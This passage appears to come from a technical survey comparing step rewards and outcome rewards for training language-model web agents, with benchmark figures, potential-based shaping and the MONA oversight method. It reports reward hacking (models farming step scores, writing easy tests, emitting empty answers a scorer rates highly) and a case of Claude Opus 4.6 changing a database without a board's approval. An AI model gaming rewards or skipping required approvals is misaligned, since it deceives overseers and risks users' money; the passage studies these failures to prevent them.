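The contribution of outside knowledge is clearest in three games that Yuan, Xu and colleagues used. A program that can solve the game gives +1 for one of the best available moves, 0 for any other legal move and −1 for an illegal move. Qwen3-4B trained this way solved 80.6% of Sudoku puzzles, compared with 29.0% under GRPO. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, the figures were 28.4% and 12.2%. The paper doesn't compare this method with training the model to imitate the solver, which would use the same knowledge.

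Errors in the scores removed most of the benefit. When Yuan, Xu and colleagues swapped the labels "best" and "merely legal" on 20% of the legal Sokoban moves, success fell from 28.4% to 14.6%. With 40% swapped, it was 16.8%, so more errors didn't always mean less success, but both figures are close to the 12.2% for outcome rewards. WebArbiter picks the wrong action on about a quarter of its benchmark's pages, which makes it doubtful that today's web scorers are accurate enough for this kind of training.

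Fan, Zheng and colleagues tested frequent scores based on little knowledge. A simple rule gave each step in a household task a 1 if it was valid, had an effect and didn't repeat an earlier step, and a 0 otherwise. After 60 rounds of training, the agent succeeded on 11.4% of tasks with the rule, 37.1% with outcome rewards alone and 72.1% with the decision model. The agent trained with the rule had learned to look around and check its inventory, which earned it points without advancing the task.

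Outcomes alone can also provide feedback on individual actions. GiGPO and GraphGPO, newer methods related to GRPO, compare how attempts that passed through the same state ended after different actions there. GraphGPO reached 73.8% on WebShop without any step scorer, slightly more than the 72.2% for GRPO with step scores. Part of that lead may come from GraphGPO's software, which gives the agent a fuller description of each page. In the same software, GRPO with step scores reached 74.9%. Adding step scores to GraphGPO raised its result only from 73.8% to 75.9%. A developer whose agent often revisits the same pages may therefore get most of the benefit of a PRM without building one.

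Step rewards also need to be combined with a reward for the final result. Xu and colleagues trained one version of their question-answering agent only on whether it found the right evidence, judged against human annotations. It answered 47.3% of questions correctly, barely more than the untrained model. Combining the same evidence reward with an outcome reward raised this to 61.4%.

### The case for outcomes alone

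Some well-known systems did without step rewards. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) points out that the developers of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from January 2025, list PRMs among their unsuccessful attempts. They found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether a step was correct. They also expected a learned PRM to invite reward hacking and need costly retraining. Defining a step is easier for web agents, because each browser command is one, but the other objections still apply.

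Outcome rewards have also worked on websites. In *WebRL* (2024), Qi, Liu and colleagues raised Llama 3.1 8B's success rate on WebArena-Lite from 4.8% to 42.4% by training it with a model that judged only whether the finished attempt had succeeded. Wei and colleagues reached 44.8% with the same base model in *WebAgent-R1* (2025), also using only success or failure. For comparison, GPT-4o completed 39.4% of these tasks when Web-Shepherd chose among its actions, although the software differed. Neither training study tested step rewards, so the results show that success signals can be enough on a resettable test site, but not whether step rewards would have helped.

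*RSPO* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) also gives direct evidence that the two kinds of reward can conflict. The paper trained a step scorer so that its scores for an attempt add up to the outcome, much like the least-squares regression described earlier, and then trained an agent on WebShop with these scores alone. The agent's success rate rose at first and then fell, while its average score kept climbing. A likely reason is that the scores only had to add up correctly for the kinds of attempts in the scorer's training data. As the agent learned to seek high scores, it moved towards behaviour those data did not cover.

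Their remedy uses step rewards only to find new behaviour. A copy of the agent trains on step rewards for three updates and then collects attempts. The software replaces the step rewards on those attempts with their true outcomes, and the main agent learns from the most successful ones alongside its own. With GRPO, this raised the success rate on WebShop from 65.1% to 70.6%. When the copy trained on outcomes instead, the rate was 64.1%, so the step rewards seem to have helped the agent find successful attempts it would otherwise have missed. However, results varied by four to six points between training runs.

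### Collecting rewards without finishing the task

Suppose a shopping agent gets a reward of 0.1 for each item it adds to the basket and 1 for a correct purchase. It can collect the 0.1 repeatedly by removing an item and adding it again. Twenty additions earn twice as much as a correct purchase.

Cheng and colleagues saw a similar failure when they trained a mathematics model on the sum of its step scores. Their PRM gave high scores to steps that discussed how to approach a problem and low scores to flawed attempts to solve it. The model learned to discuss problems without solving them. Training collapsed after 25 updates, and by update 80 the average benchmark score had fallen from 39.5% to about 30%.

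#### Paying for changes in progress

Potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999, removes the profit from such loops. The developer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which estimates how far the task has come. A step from state s to state s′ then earns an extra reward of:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

When the discount factor γ is 1, adding an item might raise the potential by 0.1 and give a reward of 0.1. Removing the item lowers the potential again and gives a reward of −0.1, so the total reward for adding and then removing it is zero.

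Over a whole attempt, the potentials of all intermediate states cancel, leaving only the final potential minus the first. If the developer sets the potential to 0 whenever an attempt ends, the extra rewards add up to −Φ(s₁), which is the same for every attempt from the same starting point. The policy that was best under the original reward is therefore still the best. The short booking shows how this works:

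| Step | Potential before | Potential after | Extra reward | Outcome reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the right date | 0 | 0.3 | +0.3 | 0 | +0.3 |
| Pick the right flight | 0.3 | 0.6 | +0.3 | 0 | +0.3 |
| Press "Buy" | 0.6 | 0 | −0.6 | 1 | +0.4 |
| **Whole booking** | | | **0** | **1** | **1** |

The agent gets feedback from the first step, but the total reward for the booking is still 1. The final 0 matters because if an agent could stop at the summary page and keep the 0.6, stopping would have a higher expected reward than a purchase with a 50% chance of being right.

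Web-Shepherd's score measures progress through a checklist, so a developer could use it as a potential and reward only the changes in it. An inaccurate potential may slow learning, but it can't make a worse policy optimal. Shaping also preserves any fault in the original reward. If a wrong ticket and giving up both earn 0, they still earn the same after shaping.

DM-PRM and the method of Yuan, Xu and colleagues don't have this guarantee, as both papers acknowledge. Both methods credit each action only with its own score and rely on the scorer to give low scores to repeated or useless steps.

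#### Using the worst step

Cheng and colleagues replace the sum of the step scores with the minimum. Suppose the three steps of a booking score 0.9, −0.8 and 0.7, where the −0.8 is for picking the wrong flight. The sum is 0.8, and five pointless clicks scoring 0.5 each would raise it to 3.3. The minimum is −0.8 in both cases, so the extra clicks do not increase the reward.

In practice, they multiply each score rᵢ by a weight and then add up the results as usual:

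weight of step i = exp(−rᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(−rⱼ/T)

The experiments used T = 0.1, which puts almost all the weight on the worst step. This kept training stable for more than 200 updates. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 45.6% on five mathematics benchmarks when trained with step scores alone, compared with 43.8% with outcome rewards alone. Using both, with known answers for only a tenth of the problems, raised the average to 47.6%.

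The minimum delayed reward hacking but did not prevent it. In a run with a related model and no outcome rewards, the true success rate dropped sharply at update 270. The model had started giving empty or irrelevant answers, such as "Happy Birthday", which the PRM scored highly. The PRM scores each step from the text up to that point, so its scores could not account for the fact that nothing more would follow. The runs that included some known answers avoided this.

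For agents, the minimum gives no credit for correcting a mistake, which is also a weakness of the weakest-link method for training a PRM.

#### Learning to buy less

Fan, Zheng and colleagues encountered a different problem on WebShop. An untrained agent usually buys the wrong product, so its purchases averaged a score of 0.08, compared with 0.46 for searches and 0.20 for all steps. Because credit was measured against the overall average, searches received positive credit and purchases received negative credit. In a pilot run, attempts ending in a purchase fell from 39 to 23 out of 128 within three rounds of training.

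Comparing each step only with steps of the same kind solved this problem. A purchase now earns positive credit if it scores above the average purchase for the same task, and the choice between buying and searching depends on the outcome reward.

This is an improvement in a simulated shop, because the agent can't succeed without buying and a wrong purchase costs nothing. An agent with a real credit card should buy less if most of its purchases are wrong. When the method compares purchases only with each other, the step scores no longer discourage buying, and a 0-or-1 outcome reward doesn't discourage it either. A developer who uses this method for real purchases should subtract the loss from the outcome reward.

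### Right results by unacceptable routes

Outcome rewards have the opposite fault, because an agent can earn them by reaching the right result in an unacceptable way. Suppose a booking agent gets the right ticket 80% of the time when it first asks the traveller for approval and 90% of the time when it doesn't. If the reward depends only on the ticket, training makes the agent less likely to ask.

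In some of Khurdi's test runs, Claude Opus 4.6 took such a shortcut by changing a database without a board's approval. A reward that only checked whether the database contained the change would count those runs as successes, so further training with that reward would make the shortcut more common.

The simplest fix is to make the outcome reward depend on whether the agent followed the procedure. The developer can give a reward of 0 to any attempt whose record shows no approval, no matter how good the ticket is. This doesn't require scoring each step, but it only covers violations that the developer has thought of and that leave a trace in the record.

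Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose a more general approach in *MONA* (2025), which stands for "myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval". In ordinary reinforcement learning, a reward at the end also strengthens the earlier steps that led to it. Under MONA, an overseer judges each action by how good the overseer expects its consequences to be. Only that approval and any immediate reward are used to reinforce the action, not later rewards.

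Suppose the agent stores the traveller's card in a new account at step 2, which lets it skip the approval screen at step 10. Ordinary training would reinforce step 2 whenever the booking succeeded. Under MONA, the reward for step 2 depends only on the overseer's judgement of that step, so the agent has no incentive to prepare a shortcut that the overseer wouldn't approve of.

In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program, then wrote the program, and earned a reward if the program passed. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to write tests that were easy to pass, but MONA did not. With MONA, however, the agent can't learn a good plan if the overseer doesn't recognise its early steps as useful. MONA also doesn't help if a single action is enough to fool the overseer.

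Yuan, Xu and colleagues also credit each action only with its immediate score and rely on their solver to look ahead. DM-PRM differs more from MONA because it adds the outcome reward and gives the decision model the result of the attempt. If an agent skips the approval and happens to buy the right ticket, that information could raise the scores of the steps that led to the purchase.

### When training attempts have real effects

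Except for the customer-service tests, these comparisons took place in games, emulators, simulated sites or question-answering tasks. Outcome rewards work well in a simulator because the agent can learn from a mistaken purchase without losing any money. But the reward has to include the loss that the purchase would cause in the real world, or the agent will learn to buy a ticket even when it has only a 5% chance of being the right one.

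The WebShop agents show the result of training without such a loss. The table gives totals across all the kinds of wrong purchase that Fan, Zheng and colleagues recorded.

| Training method | Right purchase | Wrong purchase | No purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 59.1% | 36.2% | 4.7% |
| GRPO with step scores | 72.2% | 20.6% | 7.2% |
| GiGPO | 66.1% | 28.4% | 5.5% |
| GiGPO with step scores | 69.6% | 29.5% | 0.9% |
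| GraphGPO | 73.8% | 19.0% | 7.3% |
| GraphGPO with step scores | 75.9% | 16.3% | 7.9% |

Adding step scores to GRPO greatly reduced wrong purchases. Adding them to GiGPO slightly increased wrong purchases, because the agent almost stopped giving up. If a right flight gains $60 and a wrong one loses $340, as earlier, even the best agent in the table would lose about $10 per attempt on average.

Training on a live site would be far more expensive. Each WebShop run had 150 rounds of 16 tasks, with eight attempts per task, for a total of 19,200 attempts. If these attempts ended in a wrong $340 ticket at the 20.6% rate of the fully trained agent with GRPO and step scores, the wrong tickets would cost $1.3 million. With step scores, the agent reached GRPO's final success rate in half as many rounds, but even half that amount would be too much to spend. The exploring copy in Liu and colleagues'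 method would be particularly risky because it is designed to follow a reward that may be wrong.

A developer can avoid most of this cost by ending training attempts at the summary page and rewarding the agent for a correct draft. That trains the first nine steps of the booking, but not the decision to buy. The method of Yuan, Xu and colleagues can help train that decision. At each step, the policy proposes four actions, the scorer rates all of them, and the agent executes only one of the best. The update uses all four, so if one proposal is to buy the wrong ticket and another is to correct the date, training can discourage the purchase without anyone buying the ticket.

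*Agent Q* (2024) is an early example of training on live bookings. Putta, Mills and colleagues trained an agent on OpenTable, a restaurant reservation website. The agent explored actions with a tree search, and training combined a language model's ranking of the actions at each step with the final results. After a day of data collection, Llama 3 70B's success rate had risen from 18.6% to 81.7%, and it reached 95.4% when the agent also used the search at run time. Diners can usually cancel a table for free, so a mistaken reservation does little damage. Putta and colleagues warned that mistakes during the search could be hard to reverse on sites where the agent makes payments or sends emails, and that training there might need additional safety checks and human supervision.
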